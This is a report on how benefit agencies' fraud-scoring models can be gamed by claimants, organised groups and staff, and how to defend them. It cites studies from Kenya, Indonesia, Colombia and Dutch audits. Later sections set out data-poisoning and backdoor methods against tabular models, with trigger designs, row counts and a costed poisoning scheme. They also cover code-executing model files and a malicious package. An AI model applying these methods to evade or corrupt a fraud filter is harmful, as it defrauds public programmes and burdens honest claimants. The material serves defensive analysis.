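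A benefits agency can't reasonably pay claimants to manipulate their applications, so it would need another way to estimate how hard each field is to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and local staff, to predict how participants would respond. They underestimated the difficulty, but their estimates correlated at 0.75 with the measured values, so they got the order roughly right. In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues also built robust rules from survey answers to hypothetical questions. Their model predicted that these rules would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement for income and none for intelligence. An agency could put similar questions to experienced caseworkers, but it shouldn't expect more than a ranking of fields from easy to hard.

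The common alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain the model when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues chose a simulation to show how badly this can go. In it, a standard rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people manipulated their behaviour. Retraining reduced the error to 626, then to 8.4, and after a thousand rounds to 1.96. The robust rule's error started at 1.94. A benefits agency that retrains once a year would use each bad rule for a year.

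### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia decides who gets cash transfers and other help partly from a census of what poor households own. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to randomly vary the 2015 census questionnaire across all 34 provinces. The census covered 25 million households. Some provinces got a question about flat-screen televisions and others a question about the number of rooms. A separate draw determined whether each province was asked about SIM cards or type of toilet.

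About six months later, a national survey asked a sample of households about all four items. This survey plays no part in deciding who gets benefits. Even so, households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 15% less likely to report owning one. A year after that, the difference was gone. The other questions had no measurable effect at any time.

Banerjee and colleagues also obtained sales figures from retailers, which showed that television sales had not fallen in the provinces with the television question. They conclude that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from people not reporting televisions they owned. The number of active SIM cards didn't change detectably either, though that estimate is less precise.

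The experiment measured answers in a later survey, when most people had little to gain from lying. It couldn't measure how many households hid a television from the census, because provinces without the question provide no comparison. The share may have been higher in the census, since it affected benefits.

### Why people responded differently

People in both countries seem to have chosen the easiest response available. Kenyans changed their behaviour, which the app recorded directly, so they could not lie, but sending a few more texts was easy. Indonesians changed only their answers to interviewers, since a household could say it had no television without making the much larger sacrifice of going without one.

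The incentives were also clearer in Kenya. Participants who were shown the formula knew what each call was worth and received the money within days. The Indonesian census takes place every three or four years and covers 34 kinds of assets and housing characteristics, and its results go into a secret formula. The formula didn't use the new questions, but households couldn't have known that. In Colombia, by contrast, large-scale manipulation followed after officials learned the scoring rule.

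For an agency that scores claims, the Indonesian result is the closer comparison for fields that claimants declare, such as savings, which some probably lie about. The Kenyan result is closer for fields that software records automatically, such as the number of logins or messages to the agency. Some claimants would change how often they message the agency to improve their scores if they found out that the count mattered.

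### Groups that probe the filter

A lone claimant rarely learns enough to find the easiest change, but an organised group can learn by experiment. Suppose a group with stolen identities sends the example agency 50 claims in each of two versions, and the model flags half of the fraudulent claims in the first version but only a fifth in the second. The group should see about 25 payments for the first version and 40 for the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment would also bring in around $195,000. With only ten claims in each version, the group should see about five payments for the first and eight for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

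Any filter that releases money can leak information this way, whether it screens benefits, tax refunds or student aid. Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation has become common among digital lenders' borrowers as they learn which behaviours raise their credit limits. They also cite research in Chile, where more inspections to enforce a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how the inspections worked and get around them.

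Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer at the inspector general's office of the US Social Security Administration, said that criminals were looking to AI to commit fraud just as the government was looking to it for defence (Graham, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, 2026). His assessment is general and gives no measure of scale. ID.me's count of attempts to fool its face checks is firmer evidence of large-scale attacks, but it dates from 2020 and is weak evidence about today's tools.

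Generative tools would mainly reduce *c*. Forging a payslip used to take some skill, and forging a hundred different ones took a lot of time. If software can produce them in minutes, a request for supporting documents no longer makes it much harder to declare a false wage. The same applies to photographs and to the personal histories that make a stolen identity convincing. A wage record that comes directly from the tax office is unaffected, because the claimant never handles it.

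### What an adjusted claim is worth

Assume that a fraudulent claim at the example agency has a 50% chance of being flagged, that a careful adjustment reduces this to 20%, and that investigators always recognise the fraud in a flagged claim and stop the payment. The adjustment then adds 30 percentage points to the chance of getting $3,000, so it is worth $900 before counting any penalty. A fraudster would pay a forger or a dishonest insider up to that amount.

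Random checks barely change the sum. The agency checks 1% of claims at random, and 80% of adjusted claims escape the flag, so the checks catch another 0.8% of them. That takes back $24 of the expected payment. Unadjusted claims face random checks too, and lose $15 on average, so the adjustment is still worth $891. A penalty has a larger effect:

| Fraudulent claim | Chance of detection | Expected gain without a penalty | Expected gain with a $3,000 penalty |
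|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 50.5% | $1,485 | −$30 |
| Adjusted | 20.8% | $2,376 | $1,752 |

A $3,000 penalty makes ordinary fraud slightly unprofitable, but adjusted fraud remains highly profitable. The penalty also doubles the value of the adjustment, from $891 to $1,782, because whoever avoids detection now avoids the penalty as well. The agency would have to charge about $11,400 to deter adjusted fraud by penalties alone, or randomly check more than a third of all claims if it kept the penalty at $3,000.

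The 1,000 random checks are therefore mainly useful for measurement. They find about 20 frauds a year, of which the model would normally have flagged about 10. If all fraudsters made the adjustment, it would have flagged only about 4, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred years. The agency would then know it had a problem, which in this case would cost an extra $1.8 million a year. If only a quarter of fraudsters made the adjustment, the model would have flagged 8 or 9 on average, and a single year's checks couldn't distinguish that from chance.

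### Controls and who pays for them

**Matching against third-party records** does the most to make lying difficult. To hide a wage that the tax office reports, a claimant needs an employer's help, and getting it is much harder than writing a false number on a form. The agency has to pay for data feeds and for staff to resolve mismatches. Wrong or late records also burden honest claimants. If records disagreed with 2% of the example agency's honest claims, 1,960 people would have to explain themselves, almost as many as there are frauds. Matching also favours people with complete records. Someone who works for cash, as most people do in the countries that rely on asset censuses, may have nothing to match against, and the agency shouldn't treat a missing record as suspicious.

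**Giving less weight to fields that are easy to fake** makes a model somewhat less accurate when nobody is manipulating them. The loss was tiny in Kenya, where the error in normal weeks was $3.75 for the robust rule and $3.70 for the standard one, but it could be larger elsewhere. Suppose the example agency's standard model finds 1,000 frauds if nobody adjusts their claim and 400 if everyone does, while a robust model would find 900 and 800. The robust model then finds more fraud only if more than a fifth of fraudsters adjust their claims.

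This control can also make a model rely more on fields that nobody can change, such as age or country of birth, because these are often the hardest to fake. The model will be harder to manipulate, but honest claimants will be unable to improve their scores whatever they do, and the extra investigations may fall on particular groups. Developers should exclude such fields before retraining, or at least compare how often the new model flags each group. Training on manipulated examples can also make a model more robust, but it needs separate testing.

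**Identity proofing** works against groups because it makes each additional claim harder to file, but it doesn't stop a real person from lying about their own income. The burden falls on people without a passport, a recent smartphone or a stable address. If proofing wrongly rejected 1% of honest applicants, 980 people a year would be locked out or delayed, close to the number of frauds the model finds. A face check with no alternative may exclude the people the benefit is for. An agency can reduce the harm by offering an in-person alternative, if it has enough staff.

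**Limits on repeated attempts** slow down experiments. The group in the example needs about 100 claims to compare two versions, so a cap on claims from one device or bank account would force it to obtain more devices and accounts. But a strict cap would also block people who share a device, such as families and the clients of shelters and advice centres. Similarly, a claimant who changes an income figure after a refusal may be probing the filter or fixing a mistake. It is usually better to keep every version of a claim and send suspicious patterns to a person than to refuse the next attempt automatically. Keeping details of the model secret also slows probing, but it reduces accountability.

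**Penalties** affect only people whom the agency can identify and who have something to lose. A group that uses stolen identities will never pay, and a careless agency might pursue the person whose identity was stolen. Honest mistakes are a greater concern. The example agency investigates 4,000 honest claimants a year because of the model. If investigators mistook an innocent error for fraud in 1% of those cases, 40 people would each face an undeserved penalty of $11,400, almost four times the benefit they had applied for. A penalty large enough to deter careful fraudsters is therefore defensible only if the agency first proves intent, which takes far more work than finding a false number.

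## Preventing staff from altering records, scores and thresholds

Penalties and identity checks target applicants, but staff can change a claim's result more easily because they already have access to its fields (including subjective ratings like Rotterdam's), its flag and sometimes the threshold. Many also know roughly what raises a score. Research on attacks against machine learning mostly concerns outsiders who change an input and watch the output, so it probably understates how much of an agency's risk comes from its own staff.

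If an investigator at the example agency agrees to clear any flag on a fraudulent claim, only the random checks remain, and the claim's expected value rises from $1,485 to $2,970. That increase of $1,485 is larger than the $891 the applicant could gain from a careful adjustment, and the investigator doesn't need to understand the model.

### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994 to 2003, Colombia used a household survey called the Census of the Poor, or Sisbén, to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other help. Each family had a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with 47 or less qualified. Municipal staff interviewed families and entered their answers. Software from the central government then calculated the score from about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education and household members.

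*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) describes how local politicians exploited this arrangement, first by timing interviews and then by changing scores. Camacho and Conover's 2010 working paper analyses the records of about 18 million people in urban areas.

Municipalities could choose when to interview residents, many of whom believed that an interview alone would get them the benefit. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most clearly before the one in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

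Some time after July 1997, municipal administrators received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the threshold of 47 than just above it. In each of the four previous years, the estimated drop in the distribution at the threshold was between 0.02 and 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001. These figures are apparently in percentage points of the people interviewed each year.

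Officials rarely overwrote the final score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the stored ones, and scores still clustered at 47. The answers themselves must have been falsified. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. They came from different neighbourhoods but had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with half of the respondents in a representative survey from 1993.

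The pile-up was larger where mayoral elections were competitive. When the winner's margin in the previous election was one standard deviation smaller (about 18 percentage points of the vote), the jump at the threshold before the next election was 0.18 standard deviations larger. This effect is modest and based on only 132 observations. Camacho and Conover found no such link in interviews from outside the six months before an election, which fits the idea that politicians wanted votes.

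They also tested several innocent explanations. The formula doesn't produce unusually many scores just below 47. A recession in 1999 could have made people poorer, but scores calculated from a separate 2003 household survey showed no jump. Municipalities didn't turn to poorer neighbourhoods over time either. By their rough estimate, about three million people had altered scores, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have needed the help anyway, in which case the formula was also at fault.

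The case is good evidence about staff behavior, but not about how models learn from false data, because the score came from a fixed formula rather than a learned model. The officials who controlled the answers knew which ones would qualify a family, and their party could gain votes from the result. A learned model's rule is harder to discover than one printed in a pamphlet, but an official who sees the score change after each edit can find a passing combination without knowing the rule. Data-entry screens should therefore not show the score.

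Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite research that found individuals manipulating this second version too. Municipalities still carry out the surveys under the fourth version, introduced in 2020, according to a presentation by Pabon. The system now cross-checks records automatically, and its latest update changed the classification of about 30% of households, according to El Cronista's *Cambia la clasificación en Sisbén*. Cross-checks make it easier to catch a false answer in a town hall, but they also make access to the central system more valuable, because one change there can affect millions of families.

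### Counting cases on each side of the threshold

An agency can look for the Colombian pattern in its own data with simple arithmetic. Suppose it expects 800 households in a narrow band of scores just below the threshold and 800 in an equally narrow band just above, but finds 1,000 below and 600 above, a gap of 400.

If each of the 1,600 households is equally likely to land on either side, the gap averages zero, with a standard deviation of √1,600, or 40. The observed gap is ten standard deviations, which practically never happens by chance. Moving one household across the threshold changes the gap by two, so the simplest explanation is that someone moved about 200 households.

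Expecting equal numbers of scores on both sides of the threshold can raise false alarms. If scores naturally become rarer around the threshold, the agency might expect 850 below and 750 above, and that gap of 100 would look like 2.5 standard deviations even if nobody had altered a score. The economist Justin McCrary's test, published in 2008, avoids this problem by fitting the trend in the number of scores separately on each side and comparing the two estimates at the threshold. Scores from years before staff knew the rule are also a useful comparison, as in Colombia.

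A jump doesn't show who caused it. Applicants may have lied, or actually cut their working hours, to qualify. Some scores are also naturally more common than others, especially in models built from decision trees, which can give many people exactly the same score.

The absence of a jump is even weaker evidence. A test of narrow bands would have missed the 45,000 people with a score of 31 because they were so far below 47. Small-scale fraud is also hard to detect. If a caseworker normally has 20 claims in each band and moves five from one to the other, the counts become 25 and 15, a difference of only 1.6 standard deviations.

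The test usually fails when the threshold is a moving rank, as at the example agency. The Dutch benefits department had a similar arrangement between 2013 and 2020. Its risk model selected applications for manual review, and the number selected depended on how many staff were available, according to *Algoritmes getoetst*, the full Dutch report by the national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer). An insider who doesn't know next week's cut-off has to push a score well below it, so altered cases spread out instead of piling up. The agency can instead compare scores before and after staff edits, if it has kept both.

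### Access rights in Dutch government algorithms

Keeping such records is a basic control, but many agencies can't show that they do it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) set out a framework for auditing algorithms that included access and back-up controls. The court then applied it to nine algorithms, chosen partly because they carried high risks and affected many people. Only three met all the basic requirements, according to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

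According to the Dutch report, six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, or whether only the necessary staff could change the algorithm. One of the six runs the rules for housing benefit, part of a system that pays €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022).

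The auditors reported missing controls but did not report tampering. Most of the nine algorithms were fairly simple sets of rules, but learned models have the same weakness, because a clerk with too many access rights can change either kind.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) also objected when organisations answered questions about a particular algorithm by citing their general IT controls. An organisation-wide password policy may not prevent a developer from changing the risk threshold. The court recommends that only a few staff be able to change the code, that every change follow a fixed procedure and be reversible, and that logs record who did what.

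Several organisations disputed the findings. The government said the police had taken many of the required measures but had not documented them well enough. Officials responsible for IT and privacy judged all six algorithms safe enough to keep running while the organisations fixed the problems. Auditors and new managers cannot check an undocumented control, even though it may well work.

Progress since then is hard to measure. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined algorithms used in border checks and again asked for working IT controls, according to its later budget letter. Its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations, which had not weighed the risks of more than half of them. That count covers risk assessment in general, so it doesn't show whether access control has improved. One of the six algorithms that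 failed, the police's crime-prediction system, is due to be discontinued, according to a February 2026 NL Times headline.

### Separate duties and least privilege

Separation of duties means that the same person can't enter a claim's data, change the model and decide the claim. In Colombia, the central government controlled the program, but municipalities controlled all of its inputs. At the example agency, the caseworker who rates a claim should not investigate it, and neither the caseworker nor the investigator should be able to release the payment. When this works, the agency can name a different person for each step of any paid claim.

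Separating duties works much better if software assigns the cases at random. An investigator's promise to clear a flag is worth $1,485 if the claim is sure to reach that investigator, but only about $74 if it is randomly assigned to one of 20. Staff can still collude, and the 45,000 identical scores in Colombia suggest that people at several steps of the process can take part or ignore it, so someone from another office should repeat a sample of interviews. If a caseworker has falsified 10 of 500 claims, rechecking 50 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

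Least privilege means that each account has only the rights its owner's job requires. An agency can show that it works with a current list of every account that can read or change the records, the model or the threshold, with a reason for each. Six Dutch organisations would have struggled to produce such a list. An agency should also test the list by logging in as a caseworker and trying to change the threshold. The attempt should fail and appear in the log.

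Limiting access rights can't stop staff from misusing the rights they need. A caseworker who has to enter ratings can enter false ones. The limits also delay work when staff are ill and a colleague lacks the rights to take over, so agencies tend to give out extra rights and forget to remove them. Temporary rights should therefore expire automatically.

### Logs that users can't edit

A useful log records who changed a field and when, the old and new values, the score before and after the change, and the model version. The log should be kept on a separate system where the people who run the scoring software do not have permission to alter or delete entries, because an administrator who can edit the log can hide any other changes they make.

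With a working log, the agency can recompute any past score from the data and model used that day. If the result doesn't match the recorded score, that suggests someone overwrote the score or changed a setting. In Colombia, one part of the score didn't match for 11% of people, mostly because municipalities entered that year's minimum wage themselves and some apparently got it wrong. Camacho and Conover couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. A log of settings would at least have shown who entered each figure and when.

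Rebuilding a score doesn't reveal false answers, because the calculation is still correct, but the history of edits can help. If 400 edits in a year moved claims across the cut-off, and honest corrections were equally likely to go in either direction, the agency would expect about 200 each way. A count of 260 edits removing a flag and 140 adding one would be six standard deviations from the expected count. However, honest corrections may not be balanced, because staff look harder at flagged claims, so it is safer to compare offices with each other than to assume an even split.

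### Reviewing overrides

The Dutch tool that checks passport photos records which official made each decision and with which version of the software. If an official overrides the tool by accepting a photo it would reject, linked systems keep the reason for 16 years, according to the Tweede Kamer document. Despite these records, the agency responsible for the tool failed the 2022 audit, partly because it could not check whether the supplier's algorithm worked.

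The Dutch service that alerts municipalities to overlapping benefits has the opposite gap. It passed the audit, with good access controls, but the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on the alerts or how often the alerts were correct. If a municipal official ignored an alert about a friend, national statistics would not show it.

At the example agency, each of the 20 investigators receives 250 flagged claims a year and should find about 50 frauds, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 25 would be four standard deviations below the average and would need an explanation. An investigator who finds 50 frauds but hides five would report 45, which is within normal variation. If a colleague re-examines 20 of that investigator's 205 cleared claims, the chance of catching at least one of the five is about 40%. Doing this for all 20 investigators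 adds 400 examinations a year to the existing 6,000.

Reviewers should treat an unusual pattern as a reason to read the files, not as proof. Among 20 honest investigators, one will fall two standard deviations below the average by chance about every other year. Some investigators may also have harder cases if the agency doesn't assign claims at random. If managers treat every override as suspicious, staff will learn to agree with the model, and the agency will lose the human check that protects honest claimants from the model's mistakes.

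### Approving threshold changes

A changed threshold can affect thousands of claims without leaving a trace in any individual file. Suppose a manager at the example agency changes the threshold so that 4,000 claims are flagged instead of 5,000, and 10% of the 1,000 dropped claims are fraudulent. The agency loses $300,000 a year. The change also spares 900 honest people an investigation and saves staff time, so it may be reasonable, but a corrupt manager could use the same benefits to justify it.

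A second person from outside the manager's team should therefore approve the change before it takes effect. The request should give the reason, the expected number of flags and the estimated fraud missed, and the approver should check any claim about staff shortages against the rota. The same procedure should cover other settings that affect many scores, such as the minimum wage in Colombia's formula. When the control works, every change in the log has a matching earlier approval, and the software rejects unapproved changes.

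A formal approval process does not by itself prevent unapproved changes. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency submitted changes to its algorithm for Covid-19 business subsidies to the ministry, but it was one of the six organisations that could not show who had the technical right to make changes. Anyone with that right could have made changes without consulting the ministry. Emergencies, such as a broken data feed that suddenly flags thousands of people, still need a faster route. One person can make a temporary change, as long as it expires within a day or so unless a second person approves it.

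## Protecting training data, model files and retraining

Retraining is the biggest change the example agency makes to its model each year, and an approval procedure for threshold changes doesn't cover it. Retraining can change every score at once, and how the scores change depends on what investigators recorded over the previous twelve months. Anyone who can influence those records can therefore influence the next model without access to the current one.

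### Six steps from claim to new model

Flags lead to investigations, investigations produce labels, and labels train the next model, which then decides the next flags. Outsiders, staff and suppliers can interfere at different points:

| Step | Outsider | Insider | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency receives claims | Files many claims of one kind | Alters fields in a record | Sends false values through a data feed |
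| The model flags 5,000 claims | Adds decoys that take up places on the list | Removes a flag or moves the threshold | Changes the scores of a hosted model |
| Investigators record the results | Supplies genuine or forged proof | Records "no fraud" for a fraudulent claim | Corrupts the case-management software |
| Staff add the results to the training table | No direct access | Edits or deletes rows | Delivers a corrupted outside dataset |
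| Developers train a new model | No direct access | Changes the code or settings | Tampers with a library or training service |
| The agency installs the model | No direct access | Swaps the file | Delivers a file with hidden behaviour or code |

Outsiders can't set a label themselves unless they break in. They have to submit claims that an honest investigator will clear, which is slow and expensive. An insider with write access to the training table can change labels in a few minutes.

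### Wrong labels

The simplest kind of poisoning changes only the records' labels. Models built from decision trees can cope with many wrong labels if the errors are random, because the errors spread over all kinds of cases and the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones in most groups. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a gradient boosting machine, the type Rotterdam used, held up well, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many independently trained trees, lost accuracy almost in proportion to the share of flipped labels.

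An attacker who chooses which labels to flip does far more damage than one who flips them at random. A decision tree picks each test by how well it separates the labels, and the tests near the bottom are chosen from few rows of training data, so a few flips can change them. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) find the most harmful flips quickly by retraining only the part of the tree that a flip disturbs to estimate its effect.

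With up to 10% of labels flipped, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value) of the tree-based models fell from 0.88 to 0.39 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.70 on another, a collection of spam emails. Two defences helped only partly. One replaces a row's label if most of the similar rows have a different label, and the other trains many models on small parts of the data and lets them vote. With either defence, the F1 score was still about 0.16 lower on average than that of a model trained on clean data.

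The attacker in these tests knew all the training data and the exact settings. Flipping 10% of the example agency's yearly labels would mean changing the labels from 600 investigations. Calzavara and colleagues left boosted trees to future work, so their results show that deliberately chosen label flips are a risk but can't be applied directly to a boosted-tree model like Rotterdam's.

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47% and its overall accuracy from 97% to 75%. Vassilev and colleagues say that developers can usually detect such general attacks through ordinary performance measures. But a fraud group only needs low scores for its own claims, so it has no reason to damage the whole model.

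### Poisoning one group of claims

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes how attackers could reverse the loan-default labels of certain borrower profiles so that a lender's model learns to approve risky loans. Experiments on census records in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) suggest how much data such an attack needs. The attacker never saw the training data but had similar records, and used them to pick members of a group, mislabel them and add them to the training data. When the added rows equalled half the group's size, the model's error on the worst-hit group rose by 31 percentage points. The error rose by 47 points when the added rows equalled the group's size, but by only 25 when they equalled twice its size, so adding more poisoned rows doesn't reliably do more harm.

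The increases averaged only 10 to 16 points over the ten worst-hit groups. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied why some groups are so much easier to poison than others. For each group, they estimated the smallest number of poisoned rows needed to make a simple linear model misclassify half the group. The easiest targets were groups that a model could misclassify while still fitting the clean data almost as well as before.

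Small, distinctive groups often fit that description. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), label flipping cut the accuracy of one type of linear classifier to 2.8% on one cluster of census records, and the effect weakened as the group grew. Rotterdam's 52 young recipients would have been such a target. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and cite an impossibility result for defenses against attacks on subgroups.

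### From 40% to 10%

An outsider can get a similar effect without any false labels. Suppose the example agency's training table contains 100 past claims of one profile, such as self-employed people in one district who recently changed banks, and 40 of them were fraudulent. A model that has learned this rate gives new claims of that profile a score of about 0.40, so the agency flags them all. A fraud group then arranges for 300 clean-looking claims with the same profile. Investigators find nothing wrong with them and record "no fraud". The next model learns from 40 frauds in 400 claims, and the score drops to 0.10.

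That may not be enough. If about 10% of the 1,000 lowest-ranked claims on the agency's list are fraudulent, a score of 0.10 puts the profile near the bottom of the list but probably still on it. To reach a rate *r*, the group needs 40/*r* − 100 clean claims, which is 700 for a rate of 5%. The attack works best if all of them arrive before the same retraining. If the group spreads them over two years and the profile drops off the list after the first year, the agency will stop investigating these claims, and the later ones will produce almost no labels.

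The claims also have to be genuine, or nearly so. A group whose forged claims can survive an investigation already earns $3,000 from each and has little need for a lower score. Poisoning makes sense for a group that can recruit honest claimants but can't fool investigators. If it pays 700 entitled people $500 each to apply with the right details, it spends $350,000. After the retraining, it files 200 fraudulent claims with the same profile. The agency would previously have caught all of them, but now only random checks remain, which find about two. The other 198 bring in $594,000, for a first-year profit of $244,000.

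The attack is even more profitable in the second year, because two new fraud labels among 800 old rows barely change the score and the group can file another 200 claims without paying for more clean ones. But a lone applicant could never recover the cost, and an impatient group would dislike spending money for up to a year before earning any. There's also a good chance that one of the 700 recruits would reveal the scheme. The most plausible attacker is an organised group with a ready supply of real people, such as a dishonest benefits adviser with many clients.

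A dishonest insider could achieve the same effect by changing a tenth as many rows as the 300 clean claims. Changing 30 of the 40 fraud labels to "no fraud" leaves 10 labeled frauds in 100 claims, again 10%, and alters only 0.5% of one year's labels. If software assigns cases at random among 20 investigators, each sees only about two of the 40 frauds, so the main risk is someone who can edit the table.

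*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) reports some contrary evidence from tests in which an attacker chose which genuine, correctly labelled rows a model would learn from. Accuracy didn't fall systematically, even when the attacker picked 20% of the rows, from the difficult cases close to the other class. But that attacker had to keep equal numbers of both classes and tried to lower overall accuracy, whereas the fraud group changes the balance of labels within one profile and doesn't care about the other profiles.

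### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever a record contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. For a benefit claim, the trigger might be an unusual combination of rent, bank and number of dependants. The attacker adds this combination to a few training rows labelled "no fraud", and the model learns to associate it with that label.

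In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested this on tables that mix numbers with categories such as occupation. They converted the categories to numbers and searched for one set of changes that would push almost any record towards the attacker's chosen class. They ran the search on a neural network they could inspect, then used the result to poison data for XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library. With 1% of the training rows altered, the backdoor worked on about 99% of triggered census records and 94–95% of triggered records from a bank's marketing campaign. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. At the example agency, 1% of a year's labels would be 60 rows.

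In the card-fraud test, XGBoost classed 99.9% of triggered payments as legitimate, but a clean model might score nearly as high because 99.8% of all payments in that dataset are legitimate. The reverse trigger, which made the model class 99.9% of payments as fraudulent, is stronger evidence. An attacker could use such a trigger to overwhelm investigators with false alarms or to get honest people investigated.

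The checks on a claim form would reject a trigger made of impossible values, but attackers can use plausible values instead. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), three common values in a rare combination also worked in most tests, though they sometimes required poisoning up to 3% of the rows. In the same experiments, a version of the attack that left all labels correct, as an outsider would have to, worked on loan data with about twice as many poisoned rows. However, its trigger was a value outside the normal range, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could get past a well-designed form.

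Ordinary testing misses backdoors because the test records don't contain the trigger. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in image classifiers, including random forests, worked at least 97% of the time, and accuracy on images without the trigger never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points.

Specialised detectors have a mixed record. Spectral Signatures, for example, looks for training rows that cause unusual activity inside a neural network. It separated most poisoned rows from clean ones in the 2023 experiments, but Tajalli and colleagues evaded it in over 78% of cases. A typical fraud model would need another check because it uses boosted trees, which have no internal layer for Spectral Signatures to examine. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work showing that defenders can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the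 data without further assumptions about the attack.

The attack is faster against some newer models. A tabular foundation model comes already trained on many tables, and the agency supplies a set of labelled examples along with each new case. Nassiri and colleagues altered 10 of 2,000 such examples in network-traffic data, and the two models they tested then classified 96% and 99.7% of network attacks containing a trigger value as harmless. This value was extreme enough that a range check should catch it. An agency that uses this kind of model has no annual retraining to review, so it should protect the file of examples as carefully as the model.

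### The record so far

The public record contains no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a government's predictive model. The real cases Vassilev and colleagues list are commercial. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files. All three systems updated themselves continuously from data that outsiders sent.

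A fraud model that is retrained once a year on investigated cases is harder for an attacker to influence. Colombian officials falsified welfare data on a huge scale, but no model was trained on it. The lack of confirmed poisoning cases is weak reassurance, because an agency that doesn't know who can edit its training data would probably not recognise poisoning. The experiments show that the attacks work in a laboratory, usually with more access than an outsider would have, but not how often anyone tries them. For most agencies, a dishonest or careless insider is a more realistic threat than an attacker using a mathematically optimised trigger.

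### Blind spots without an attacker

Even without an attack, a model can keep underestimating fraud in one group of claims. Suppose two profiles each have 1,000 claims a year and a true fraud rate of 10%, but by chance the rate in past cases is 12% for one and 8% for the other. If the agency can investigate only one profile, it picks the one at 12%. New results lower that estimate towards 10%, which is still above 8%. The other profile gets no new labels, so its estimate stays at 8% and the agency continues to leave it uninvestigated, missing 100 frauds a year.

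Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random checks correct it, but slowly. A 1% random check covers only ten claims of the neglected profile each year, too few to tell a fraud rate of 8% from one of 10%. If the rate rose to 30%, about three of the ten would be fraudulent, and the agency would have reason to look closer.

Some developers fill in the missing labels by marking every uninvestigated claim "no fraud". At the example agency, that would mislabel about 990 undetected frauds in the training table, almost as many as the 1,000 frauds investigators found using the model.

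Neglected and poisoned profiles both have low scores and more fraud than those scores suggest, but the training table can help tell them apart. A neglected profile has few recent rows, while a poisoned one has a sudden increase in clean cases or altered old labels. An agency should check those rows before it accuses anyone.

### Model files that run code

Poisoned data can only make a model give wrong answers, but a tampered model file may also take over the computer that loads it. Python's pickle format, a common way to save models, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and these instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Loading a pickle file from an untrusted source therefore means running any code it contains, with access to whatever the scoring server can reach. Testing the model's accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the code runs when the file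 is loaded, before any test.

R, a language popular with statisticians, had a related flaw in how it read RDS files. HiddenLayer, a security company, disclosed it in April 2024 as CVE-2024-27322. An attacker could put a "promise", an expression that R evaluates only when it is first used, in a file. An analyst who opened what looked like a dataset or model could then unknowingly run the attacker's code. R 4.4.0, released that month, rejects such files. An agency that keeps an older version to reproduce past results is still exposed. Even the new version doesn't make files from unknown sources safe, because R objects can contain code in other ways.

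Safer formats store only the model's structure and numbers. XGBoost, for example, can save its trees as JSON, a plain text format, with each entry a test or a value. Such a file can still contain a backdoor, because the software processes a malicious test like any other.

### Libraries and vendors

Most agencies use learning algorithms from open-source libraries, which depend on other libraries. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public package index, and people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also installed the package. Developers can reduce this risk by installing specified versions from an internal store and checking each file's cryptographic hash against a known value. They then have to add security fixes themselves, which takes time every month.

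Outsourced training adds risks that may not be visible in the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that change the structure of a neural network during training or manipulate the random numbers that training relies on. They regard robustness against poisoned models from suppliers as a critical open problem.

If a vendor hosts the model, the agency sends records and receives scores, and the vendor can replace the model without telling anyone. The agency can catch most replacements by having the vendor score the same few hundred invented records every week. If any score differs from the previous week's, the model or its data processing has changed. This check won't reveal a change that affects only records containing a trigger.

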